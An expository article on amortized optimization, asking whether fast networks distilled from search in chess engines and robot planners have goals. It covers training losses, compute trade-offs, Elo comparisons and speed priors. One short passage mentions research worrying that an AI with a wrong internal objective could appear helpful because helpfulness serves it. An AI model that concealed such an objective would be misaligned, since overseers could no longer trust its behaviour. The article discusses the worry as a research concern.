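# Amortized optimization and whether fast policies distilled from search are goal-directed

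## What it means for a fast policy to have a goal

Amortized optimization makes good decisions quickly by doing most of the computing beforehand. Engineers run a slow procedure, such as a search through possible chess moves, on many problems, and train a neural network to output roughly the same answers in a single step. The trained network can then choose a chess move or steer a robot in milliseconds. However, it usually lacks the slow procedure's explicit statement of what counts as success, so it is unclear whether the network has a goal.

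A chess position from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) shows the contrast. It is White's turn, and the only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

A tree search finds the knight move by placing the knight on g6 on an internal board, working through the reply, reaching the mate, and ranking the move above the alternatives. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which repeatedly simulates lines of play and spends more simulations on the promising ones. But the engine also contains a network that can play without search. When Jenner and colleagues gave this network the bare position, it picked the same knight move in one forward pass, a single run from input to output through 15 layers. Playing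 this way, the network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

Most people would describe the search as trying to win. It is less obvious whether the network is, and the answer depends on what "trying to win" means beyond playing winning moves.

### Two ways of optimizing

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The engine and the bare network are both policies, and in this position they agree, but they differ in when they do the computation. Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes direct optimization, which computes a good response for each new situation as it arises, from amortized optimization, which learns from many solved problems a function that maps a problem straight to its solution. With enough time, a direct optimizer can search to any depth, and for chess it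 needs only the rules. An amortized player needs millions of games to learn from, and how well it plays in an unfamiliar position depends on how well its network generalizes.

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, puts the idea in symbols. Let $x$ be the context, say the joint angles and velocities of a robot, let $y$ be a candidate answer, say the torques to apply, and let $f(y; x)$ be the cost of that answer in that context. The problem is to find

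$$y^\star(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y; x).$$

A direct optimizer evaluates the objective $f$, usually many times, for each context $x$ it is given. An amortized optimizer is a function $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$ whose parameters $\theta$ are set once, by training, for a distribution of contexts. Training can minimize the average distance between $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$ and solutions already found by a slow solver, or it can minimize the average value of $f(\hat{y}_\theta(x); x)$ without a solver. Once trained, a fully amortized model, as Amos defines it, maps the context to a solution without accessing $f$. In one of Amos's examples, a network solves a batch of 1,024 statistical problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

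To amortize a cost is to spread it out, and the word came into this field through statistical inference. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described algorithms that do extra computation upfront so that they can answer later questions quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, pointed out that standard inference algorithms are memoryless, so the same question takes as much computation the second time as the first. They suspected that people do better, and asked 146 of them to guess which officers in an imaginary army would take a bribe. When a simple question came before a harder one that contained it, a person's answer to the first predicted their answer to the second (a modest correlation of 0.28), but this did not happen when the harder question came first. A second experiment found that people also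 answered the harder question faster when the simple one came first. People seem to carry over an earlier conclusion without the reasoning that led to it, and a trained policy is a very large store of such conclusions.

Many real systems fall between pure search and pure amortization. MCTS engines use networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions, so their search is partly amortized. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler case, a network trained to predict the winning chances that Stockfish, a search-based engine, assigns to each legal move. The program plays the move with the highest prediction. It compares options when it chooses a move, but every prediction comes from a forward pass, without simulating the opponent's replies. The program belongs on the amortized side because the search happened earlier, when Stockfish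 labelled the training data.

### Goals as short descriptions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better ones. In chess it might give 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Stating a goal means giving such a function or, more loosely, naming the outcome it ranks highest. A planner is a procedure that takes a goal, the current situation and a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and returns an action. For example, MCTS is a planner when given the rules of chess and a score for winning.

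A goal and a planner together determine an action for every situation, so a system can be described by naming the two. But any behavior can be described this way, even the twitching of a leg, because some utility function assigns 1 to exactly that behavior and 0 to everything else. Such a function takes as long to write down as a complete record of the behavior, so it explains nothing. The usual fix is to require that the description be shorter than that record.

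The description length of some data is the number of bits in a program that reproduces it, and the shortest possible length is its Kolmogorov complexity. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, illustrates the idea with a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form five black bars, the sender can instead transmit the much shorter message "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white, and so on". If a bad printer has flipped nine of the dots, the sender can add a list of exceptions at about ten bits per dot, which lengthens the message by only about ninety bits. If the printer has flipped a quarter of the dots at random, even the best code for the exceptions needs about 730 bits and most of the saving is gone, and if it has flipped half, there is no saving. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of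 the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot record, whether or not anyone has found it.

A goal can make a description of behavior shorter. Suppose a robot in a maze of 100 by 100 squares has a fixed choice among four moves in each square. A table of its choices takes two bits per square, or 20,000 bits in all. If the robot always follows a shortest route to the exit, someone who already has the map can replace the table with that one instruction and a rule for ties. Together these take perhaps a few hundred bits, and the instruction gets no longer when the maze grows. For the robot to count as having a goal, the goal has to be what makes the description short. A short description alone isn't enough, since "always go left" is shorter still and few people would call it a goal.

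Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) ties goals to prediction, using a chess computer as its example. An opponent can try to predict the machine's moves from its physics (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but neither method is practical for a good chess computer. The opponent can instead take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine has certain information and goals and working out the most rational move given them. The predictions don't depend on whether the machine really has desires, and Dennett treats adopting the stance as a pragmatic decision.

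The intentional stance predicts chess moves imperfectly, but Dennett estimates in a later paper that it usually rules out ninety percent of the legal ones. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, so specifying one takes 4.9 bits. If only three remain, it takes 1.6. Assuming that the machine plays to win therefore saves about 3.3 bits a move, or some 130 bits over forty moves, so the total saving soon exceeds the length of a short statement of the goal. This calculation leaves out the work of finding the three good moves.

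### Four meanings of "goal-directed"

By Dennett's standard the engine and the bare network come out alike wherever they play alike. Many people want more than that from the word "goal-directed", and it covers at least four different claims about a system:

- Prediction: the assumption that the system pursues a certain goal predicts what it does.
- Search: the system chooses by comparing the outcomes of several possible actions.
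- Responsiveness: when the consequences of its actions change, it changes its actions so that they still serve the goal. Psychologists use tests of this kind to tell goal-directed action from habit.
- Selection: the system is the way it is because some process favored versions that brought about a certain outcome.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, quantify the prediction sense. In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or its right and walks toward it 80 percent of the time. An observer who assumes the mouse is after the cheese but errs 20 percent of the time gives its choices an average log probability of $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Guessing at random gives $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.69$. The difference, 0.19, is the degree to which the mouse is goal-directed toward the cheese. A mouse that always walked toward the cheese would score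 0.69. The calculation uses only the mouse's choices and the utility function, not how the mouse arrives at those choices.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. One of their reasons is that goals can be specified in more or less detail. For example, winning a tennis match and winning it in under some number of minutes are different goals, and it is hard to say which of them a player has.

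The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues was trained on data that gave a winning chance of 100 percent to every forced mate Stockfish detected, near or far. So the network will sometimes pass over a mate in three for a mate in five, and since it keeps no record of its earlier moves, it may keep switching between winning plans until it draws or even loses. The goal "win the game" predicts most of its play but not this switching, while "reach positions that Stockfish scores as won" predicts both. Description length gives a reason to prefer the second goal if its better predictions save more bits than its extra words add. This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard, but anyone who defends the answer still has to choose the language in which to count the bits.

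Good predictions can also mislead us about what is going on inside a system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the worry that a capable AI system with the wrong internal objective may still look helpful, because helpful behavior is useful to it. Anyone with that worry will care about search and responsiveness, which may differ between the two chess players.

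The engine is built to search. It is not yet known whether the bare network does something similar within its 15 layers. Jenner and colleagues found that it represents the winning rook move before it outputs the knight move, but they did not test whether it compares several lines of play.

The search and the network differ more sharply in how they respond to a change of goal. Suppose the rules change so that giving checkmate loses the game. If a programmer reverses one score in a plain tree search, the search will avoid the knight move from then on. The network's input consists of the pieces on the board and a few details such as castling rights. It doesn't include the new rule, so the same weights still put the knight on g6. The search would also blunder if nobody edited it, but its goal is written in one place, and one change there affects every later decision. A network that received the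 rules as input or had a memory of recent games might also adapt.

The network does well on selection because Leela's developers trained it on records of an earlier model's searches for winning moves. A handwritten search program does less well on this criterion. Meeting it doesn't guarantee meeting the others, though. A few minutes into training, a network already has the right sort of history but plays so badly that the goal is almost useless for predicting its moves.

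So a fast policy may pass the prediction and selection tests but fail the responsiveness test and perhaps the search test. This leads to two disputes.

Whether a goal is the simplest description of a fast policy can depend on how computing time is counted. "It plays the move that a search for checkmate would choose" describes the network briefly, but generating moves from that description requires running the search. A list of the network's 109 million parameters is far longer, but it runs in an instant. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time and so favors the goal description. Measures that add a penalty for time, either logarithmic (Kt) or linear (KT), may favor the list. If they do, is it a mistake to conclude that the policy has no goal, when the search was simply done in advance?

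The other dispute is about whether the goal belongs to the training process or to the network. Millidge writes that for agents trained by reward, "all the optimization occurred during training", and the resulting policy only generalizes from what worked before. This suggests that the goal belongs to the training process. Dennett, by contrast, holds that a visitor who finds signs of natural selection on a strange planet may go straight on to ascribe desires to the creatures themselves. The creatures don't need a rule or goal written down inside them, just as a bird's wing doesn't need the principles of aerodynamics written down inside it.

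## How a search is distilled into a policy, and how much strength survives

Both disputes depend on what a network learns from a search. Distillation means training a fast network to reproduce the outputs of a slower system, and chess programmers do this in two well-documented ways. A network and a search can start from scratch and improve each other, or a network can learn from an engine that is already strong.

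### The AlphaZero loop

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and no examples of human play. It has one neural network with two outputs. For a position $s$, the policy output $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move, and the value output $v$ estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. People often call the two outputs the policy network and the value network, though they share most of their weights.

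At each turn of a training game, the program first runs the network on the current position to get move probabilities. Early in training, the network's weights are close to random, so these probabilities are useless as a guide to good moves, but the search can still use them as a starting point.

MCTS then runs 800 simulations from that position. Each simulation follows one line of play down a tree of possible continuations, and at every position along the way it picks the move with the highest sum of two terms. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, which describes a small system of the same type trained on eight graphics processors, gives the rule as

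$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} \,\right].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after move $a$, and $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for that move. $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried the move, $N(s)$ is the number that have passed through the position, and $c$ is a constant, 1.5 in Braun's system.

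Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.6 to a capture that wins a pawn and 0.3 to a quiet retreat. After 100 simulations, 70 have started with the capture and 20 with the retreat. The second term is now $1.5 \times 0.6 \times 10/71 = 0.13$ for the capture and $1.5 \times 0.3 \times 10/21 = 0.21$ for the retreat. If the two moves have equal $Q$, the next simulation tries the retreat. If later simulations find a dangerous reply to the capture, its $Q$ falls and the retreat gets most of the remaining simulations.

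When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network estimates its value. The program includes this value in the average for each move that led there, switching the sign at every turn because what is good for one player is bad for the other. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. The rules for scoring finished games are the only part of the system where people specified that winning is good.

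After the last simulation, the program divides each move's visit count by the total to get a probability distribution $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ over moves, then draws its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. If 600 of the 800 simulations went to the retreat, 160 to the capture and 40 to a third move, then $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (0.75, 0.20, 0.05)$.

The same distribution becomes the training target. Once the game has ended with result $z$, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

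$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the value estimate toward the actual result, and the last one discourages large weights. The middle term distills the search by measuring the cross-entropy between the search's distribution and the network's. In the example, the network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the cross-entropy is $-(0.75 \ln 0.3 + 0.20 \ln 0.6 + 0.05 \ln 0.1) = 1.12$. Its minimum is 0.69, when the network's probabilities equal the search's. Training therefore shifts probability from the capture to the retreat.

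The next time a similar position comes up, the network will suggest the retreat immediately. The target records how the search divided its simulations among the moves, but not the reasons for that division, such as the dangerous reply to the capture. This leaves open whether the network works out such replies internally. The next search then starts from better suggestions, so the same 800 simulations produce a better target.

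Most of the computation in this loop goes to search. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate training games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. In nine hours the system played 44 million games of chess. After four hours it was stronger than the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 computer championship, and the finished program lost no games in a 100-game match against Stockfish. But it used search in all of those games, so the results don't measure how good the network was alone.

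One of Braun's failed experiments helps show what the network learns from search. Braun tried to save computing time by giving fewer simulations to positions where a short search would already give nearly the same result as a long one. For the same total amount of search, this brought the training targets closer to those from very deep searches, but the networks trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. (Elo measures playing strength. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 percent, and a 400-point lead about 91 percent.) Braun suggests that a short search mostly returns the probabilities the network started with, so the network has little to learn from it. If that is right, the useful part of a target is the search's correction to the network's first guess.

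### Learning from Stockfish's labels

Ruoss and colleagues skipped the loop and collected about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess. Stockfish 16 then searched for 50 milliseconds on each position and another 50 milliseconds on each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations of moves. Stockfish scores a position in hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula converts this score into a winning chance, so an advantage of one pawn becomes 59 percent.

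They used these labels to train networks on three different targets:

- Action values: the network receives a position and a move, and predicts the winning chance after that move.
- State values: the network receives only a position, and predicts the winning chance of the player to move.
- Behavioral cloning: the network receives a position and predicts which move Stockfish rated best.

For the two value targets, Ruoss and colleagues cut the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 bins and trained the network to pick the right bin. The loss for a position $s$ and move $a$ is

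$$-\sum_{z} q(z) \log P_\theta(z \mid s, a),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the network's probability for bin $z$, and $q$ puts most of its weight on the correct bin and a little on its neighbors, so that a near miss costs less than a wild one. This is a cross-entropy again, but over bins of winning chance instead of over moves. For cloning, the loss is simply $-\log P_\theta(a^{\text{SF}} \mid s)$, where $a^{\text{SF}}$ is Stockfish's choice.

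The target also determines how much work remains when it is time to move. A cloned policy runs the network once and plays the most probable move. An action-value policy runs it on every legal move and plays

$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{Q}_\theta(s,a),$$

the move with the highest predicted winning chance. A state-value policy uses the rules of chess to generate the position after each legal move, and picks the one that looks worst for the opponent. So both kinds of value policy still compare the available moves one step ahead, which is a thin version of the search sense of goal-directedness.

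If a programmer changes the $\arg\max$ in this leftover comparison to an $\arg\min$, the program will pick the moves that Stockfish would rate worst. Unlike reversing the score in a tree search, this edit wouldn't make the program good at the version of chess in which checkmate loses, because every label assumes that both players will try to win from the next move on.

Action values gave the best results in small-scale tests with 9-million-parameter networks. The action-value policy solved 83 percent of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 78 percent for state values and 66 percent for cloning. Much of this advantage comes from having more data, since the same games yield about thirty times as many labeled moves as labeled positions. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three policies on the same number of labels, the state-value and action-value policies played about equally well, but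 the cloning policy was still about 250 Elo points behind. A cloning label contains only the best move, not whether the second-best was nearly as good or a blunder. AlphaZero's visit counts contain some of that information.

Training on labels from half-second searches, ten times as long as the standard ones, barely changed puzzle accuracy (83 percent, against 84 with the standard labels). The limit seems to have been how much a network of that size could learn. Memorization doesn't explain the network's successes, since only 1.3 percent of the starting positions in the full puzzle set also occur in the training data.

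### When the labels pay for themselves

Ruoss and colleagues give enough figures to estimate how many decisions their network must make before it has saved as much search as was used to label its training data.

Labeling 15.3 billion moves at 50 milliseconds each takes about 766 million seconds, which is 8,864 days, or 24 years, on a single processor. Used in the same way to choose a move, Stockfish needs about 1.53 seconds, because it spends 50 milliseconds on each legal option. The largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, needs 0.057 seconds. It therefore saves about 1.5 seconds of search per decision, and the number of decisions that repay the labels is

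$$\frac{15.3 \times 10^9 \times 0.05\ \text{s}}{1.5\ \text{s}} \approx 5 \times 10^8 .$$

That is about 500 million decisions, or nearly 13 million games if one player makes 40 moves in each. It is close to the number of positions in the training data because the teacher takes as long to label all the moves in a position as to choose a move there. So a student that runs in almost no time breaks even once it has made about as many decisions as its teacher labeled positions.

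The true figure is higher, because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the network, which took 10 million steps on 128 TPU chips. It also assumes that the network replaces this particular search. Leela, running 400 simulations per move, takes only 0.116 seconds and plays far better than the transformer. Compared with Leela, the transformer saves 0.059 seconds per decision, so it would need 13 billion decisions to save as much time as the labeling took (ignoring Leela's own training). A policy that runs on millions of devices can still reach such numbers, because the labeling and training are done once for all copies.

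The same accounting is hard to do for AlphaZero. Each search runs the network hundreds of times, so the results of earlier searches already save work during training.

### Playing strength with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among a range of programs, with 400 games per pair. Newer networks have overtaken several of these programs, but the tournament is still a useful baseline because it includes the same networks with and without search.

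| Player | Computation per move | Time per move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | one forward pass | 4.5 ms | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 simulations | 293 ms | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network only | one forward pass | 4.3 ms | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | 400 simulations | 116 ms | 2858 | 99.6% |
| 270M transformer | evaluates each legal move once | 57 ms | 2299 | 95.4% |
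| Stockfish 16, the transformer's teacher | 50 ms of search per legal move | 1,525 ms | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero and 566 to Leela without changing their weights. By the usual Elo formula, AlphaZero with search should score about 98 percent against its own policy network, and Leela with search about 96 percent against its own. The transformer is 412 points behind its teacher and should score about 9 percent against it. These gaps don't translate meaningfully into a percentage of strength retained, because the Elo scale has no natural zero.

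Puzzle scores understate the loss of strength. The transformer solves almost exactly as many puzzles as AlphaZero does with search, but is 171 Elo points weaker in actual games. Every puzzle has a known forced solution, whereas many positions in a game have none, and a single bad move at any point can lose the game.

In Braun's newer system, additional simulations help less as the search gets longer. The same 6.3-million-parameter network is rated 1,658 when it plays its most probable move without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations and 3,251 with 100,000, measured against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits. The first 100 simulations add 798 points, about as much as the next 99,900. The network's training targets came from searches of 300 to 800 simulations, so without search it plays much worse than the searches it learned from. This network is small, and larger ones may keep more of the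 search's strength.

Errors introduced by distillation can also persist when the distilled network is used with search. Braun trained a 1.3-million-parameter student on the outputs of a larger network and then let both search. The student was 176 points behind with 25 simulations each, and the gap widened to 258 points with 250 simulations each.

The best-known rating for a chess program without search is 2895, much higher than any rating in the transformer's row. The 270M transformer reached it in blitz games against people on Lichess, where 2895 is grandmaster level. Against other programs on Lichess, the same network was rated 2299.

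Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. Programs play on in lost positions that people tend to resign, which gives the transformer time to switch back and forth between winning plans and fail to win. People and programs on Lichess also rarely play each other, so the two sets of ratings may have diverged. Finally, the transformer makes occasional tactical mistakes, and programs are better at exploiting them.

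The Lichess games also used some search. When the network gave each of its top five moves a winning chance above 99 percent, the program checked this with Stockfish and, if Stockfish confirmed it, played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. This kept the program from making aimless moves in positions that were already won. The check probably affected the rating less than the choice of opponents did, but a search sometimes supplied the plan for finishing the game.

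Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow time controls of classical chess. The 2299 rating better indicates how the transformer compares with engines, and the 2895 rating how it performs against people in fast games.

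### Imitating a search and playing without one

By 2026, a network that runs once to choose a move had caught up in playing strength with one that runs once for every legal move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) distilled Leela's search into a transformer with 191 million parameters. It skipped the compute-heavy part of the AlphaZero loop, generating new self-play games, and used a fixed set of games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. The new network learned to predict how each search was divided among the legal moves and who won the game.

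In a tournament calibrated to the older results, the new network scored 2374 ± 37 when it played its most probable move. The older 270M transformer scored 2299 and needed about 56 times as much arithmetic per decision. The 75-point lead is not much larger than the uncertainty, but the reduction in computation is clear. When the new network instead evaluated every legal move and played the one it rated highest, it reached 2466.

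Most of that saving comes from running the network once per decision instead of once for every legal move, which Monroe and colleagues estimate at 20 runs. When both networks evaluate every legal move, the new one uses a little over a third of the arithmetic and rates 167 points higher. Part of this advantage comes from a design that suits the chessboard. The older transformer reads the position as a line of text, which puts two opposite corners of the board at opposite ends of the line, even though a bishop can travel between them in a single move. The new network treats each square as a unit and learns, for each position, which squares are relevant to which others. In a small-scale test, encoding the board this way added 83 Elo points compared with using a plain list of square positions. Monroe and colleagues found that the choice of teacher network mattered much less, with students reaching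 virtually the same strength whether the teacher's search used the old type of network or the new.

Search remains useful even with better distillation. When Monroe and colleagues put the new network into the full Leela engine, the engine gained more than 100 points, and versions of it beat Stockfish in several online tournaments.

Miłosz and colleagues started from this network and asked whether imitation was limiting its strength. They argue that copying a search differs from playing well without one in two ways. First, the target is wrong, because visit counts record how a search divided its effort, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search afterwards. Second, the positions are wrong, because the training games came from players that searched. Those games contain few of the bad positions that a player without search gets into and has to recover from.

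Their remedy was to let the network play against itself without any search and learn from the results. For each move, the training compares the network's estimate of the position before and after. If $v(s)$ is the expected score for the player to move, between 0 and 1, and $s'$ is the position after the move, then the advantage of the move is

$$A = \bigl(1 - v(s')\bigr) - v(s).$$

Suppose a player expects to score 0.50 before a move, and the opponent expects 0.40 after it. The player now expects 0.60, so the advantage is $0.60 - 0.50 = +0.10$, and training makes the move more likely. A second term in the loss penalizes the network for sharply lowering the probability of moves that the original network gave substantial probability. Without that term, self-play collapsed until a single line accounted for 99.9 percent of the network's play over the first four half-moves.

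After 2,000 training steps, the highest-rated version had gained 16.6 rating points, give or take 8.3, and scored 52 percent in 1,000 games against the original. A close variant raised accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, and on forced mates in four from 77 to 81 percent. Miłosz and colleagues warn that the 16.6-point gain is the best result from many configurations, so part of it is probably luck.

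A comparison run, which trained the same network for the same number of steps on puzzle solutions, gives stronger evidence of the second mismatch. The network's puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8 percent, far more than with self-play, but it became 258 points weaker in whole games. Puzzle positions differ from the positions the network reaches in its own games. "Training on winning moves" can therefore describe very different players, which is a warning for anyone who wants to infer a policy's goal from how it was selected.

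The original network ranked the correct move second in 71 percent of the puzzle positions it got wrong. Fine-tuning by self-play corrected 29 percent of these, but none of the 390 positions where the original network gave the correct move a probability below 5 percent. The full list of move probabilities thus preserves more of the search than the top move alone, and fine-tuning mostly reorders moves that were already close.

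Fixing the two mismatches gained about seventeen points, while adding search gains hundreds. One might expect similar gains if the mismatches were the main reason fast policies trail searches. Perhaps 2,000 steps were too few, or perhaps most of the gap comes from positions where the right move depends on details that no fixed number of layers can work through. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

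### Amortized planning for robots

Chess programs can search with the exact rules of the game, but a robot has no such rules for its surroundings. Engineers can instead train a world model, a network that predicts how an action will change the situation, and search for a sequence of actions whose predicted result is close to the goal. The cross-entropy method (CEM), a standard way to do this search, draws many random action sequences, runs each through the world model, keeps the best ones, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats.

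In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) amortized most of this work. In their setup, CEM tries 300 five-step sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 45,000 world-model steps per plan. LePlanner is a trained network that receives recent camera images and an image of the goal, and proposes a plan. It runs the plan through the world model, measures how far each predicted step would be from the goal, and outputs a correction. It does this three times, and a plan takes four runs of five steps, or 20 world-model steps in all.

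They tested it in four simulated tasks: moving through a doorway between two rooms, pushing a block into a target position (PushT), moving a two-jointed arm to a given pose, and placing a cube with a robot arm. The controller carried out one or five short blocks of actions before planning again.

| Task | Success, replanning after 1 block | Success, replanning after 5 blocks | Speed-up over CEM (1 block / 5 blocks) |
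|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 100% | 100% | 49× / 17× |
| PushT | 94% | 88% | 36× / 7× |
| Two-jointed arm | 100% | 100% | 18× / 4× |
| Cube | 82% | 92% | 9× / 3× |

The speed-ups are much smaller than the 2,250-fold drop in world-model steps, partly because a graphics processor can simulate many sequences at once. Still, LePlanner succeeded more often than CEM in every matched comparison. With its better setting, CEM solved 90 percent of PushT cases in Bansal and colleagues' overall results, but it solved only 34 percent when it replanned after every block.

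A separate test supports the result on PushT. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, ran the released LePlanner on 16 scenes. It solved all of them with 5.7 seconds of planning in total, or about 0.1 seconds per plan. A planner that improved its plans by gradient descent solved 7 and took about 1.7 seconds per plan. A variant of CEM solved 2, at about a third of a second per plan, but it tried only around 500 sequences each time, so its result is weak evidence of what a full search could do. Chen couldn't rule out that the public model had been trained on these scenes.

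LePlanner is only partly amortized. It replaces the trial and error of CEM with a learned way of improving a plan, but it still simulates the results of its plans before acting. Sommer and Schilling (2026), describing a similar system called RP1 in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, stress that a planner checks each decision against the world model, while an amortized policy goes straight from the situation to an action. Bansal and colleagues report that amortized policies trained to copy demonstrations do worse on tasks with a lot of physical contact, where the demonstrations contain several good solutions. If half the demonstrations show a block pushed from the left and half show it pushed from the right, a network trained to output the average action may push it from neither side. Chess policies avoid this problem because they give every move its own probability.

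RP1 simulates 9 plans per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM. In the two-room task with distant goals, RP1 succeeded 99 percent of the time and CEM 13 percent. However, CEM scored its plans with a crude measure of distance, while RP1 used a learned estimate of how many steps remained. With the same estimate, CEM succeeded 73 percent of the time. Most of the difference therefore came from the better objective, and a smaller part from learning to plan.

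More computation doesn't always help when the world model is imperfect. Chen also built a small learned planner and varied how many corrections it made at one point in each run. It succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 corrections, 8 with 8, and 7 with 12. Both additional failures happened in the same scene, where the extra corrections produced plans that scored better in the world model but failed in the simulator. One scene is weak evidence, but a contrast with chess is plausible because simulated chess moves follow the real rules. Braun's program kept getting stronger as the number of simulations increased to 100,000.

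A problem like the chess transformer's dithering between mates also came up during LePlanner's development. The usual objective rewards a plan for ending at the goal, but the robot carries out only the first part of each plan before making a new one, with a new end. A controller trained this way kept approaching the goal and putting off its arrival, so the robot didn't get there even though each plan was good by the training objective.

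Bansal and colleagues solved this by changing the loss. Their training examples come from recorded runs, so they know that a given goal was reached after, say, $q$ steps. If $d_j$ is the predicted distance from the goal after step $j$ of a plan with $H$ steps, the new loss is

$$d_q + \lambda_h\, \frac{1}{H-q} \sum_{j=q+1}^{H} d_j ,$$

which rewards arriving on time and then staying. The controller never receives $q$ as an input. After training it simply heads for the goal without delay, although nothing it is given when it acts mentions a deadline.

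## Describing a fast policy when computing time has a price

Predicting a distilled chess network's moves from its goal requires a search. The network's weights are a much longer description, but they give each move almost at once. If descriptions are judged only by length, the goal is still the better one. A critic can reply that computing time should count too, and that the weights may then be better overall. If so, the best description of the network doesn't mention a goal. The critic concludes that the search has a goal and the network distilled from it has none, even where both play the same moves. This argument depends on how many bits of length a given amount of computing counts for, and computer scientists have set that number in several ways.

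### Ways to charge for time

In a 1984 paper, the computer scientist Leonid Levin added the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write the resulting measure, Kt, as

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \left\{\, |p| + \log t(p,x) \,\right\}.$$

Here $x$ is the string of bits to be described, $|p|$ is the length in bits of a program $p$ that prints it, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps the program takes on a fixed universal computer. The logarithm is to base 2, so doubling the running time increases Kt by one, the same as adding one bit to the program. Since a program can contain a copy of $x$, Kt is at most the length of $x$, plus the logarithm of that length, plus a constant, as *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) points out.

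With this exchange rate, Kt measures how hard it would be to find a description by blind search. Suppose someone looks for a program that prints $x$ by trying every possible program, shortest first. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, so finding a program of length $\ell$ that runs for $t$ steps takes work roughly proportional to $2^{\ell} \times t$. The logarithm of that is $\ell + \log t$.

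Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, also use a measure called KT, which adds the running time itself. For a single program it is

$$KT(x) = \min_p \left\{\, |p| + t(p,x) \,\right\}.$$

They describe it as closely related to a measure by the complexity theorist Eric Allender. Each step now counts as much as one bit of program length, so a program that runs for a billion extra steps has to be a billion bits shorter to make up for it.

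*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines $K^t$, with a raised $t$, separately from Kt. $K^t$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within a fixed limit of $t$ steps. Time used within that limit does not add to the measure.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior is a probability distribution over strings that gives low probability to those that take long to compute. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, postulates that the strings no method can compute within time $t$ have a total probability at most inversely proportional to $t$. He then defines the distribution with a coin-tossing algorithm called GUESS, which starts with a time allowance of one step. Whenever the computation has used up its allowance, GUESS tosses a coin to decide whether to double the allowance or stop. Whenever the computation needs another bit of the program, GUESS tosses a coin to choose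 the bit and halves the allowance. The speed prior of $x$ is the probability that the output starts with $x$.

Suppose a particular program has length $\ell$ and needs $t$ steps. The tosses supply the right $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Because GUESS halves the allowance $\ell$ times along the way, reaching $t$ steps takes $\ell + \log t$ successful doublings, which have probability $2^{-\ell}/t$. GUESS therefore runs the program for the steps it needs with probability $2^{-2\ell}/t$. Filan and colleagues prove that the speed prior equals the sum of this probability over all programs that print $x$, up to a constant factor.

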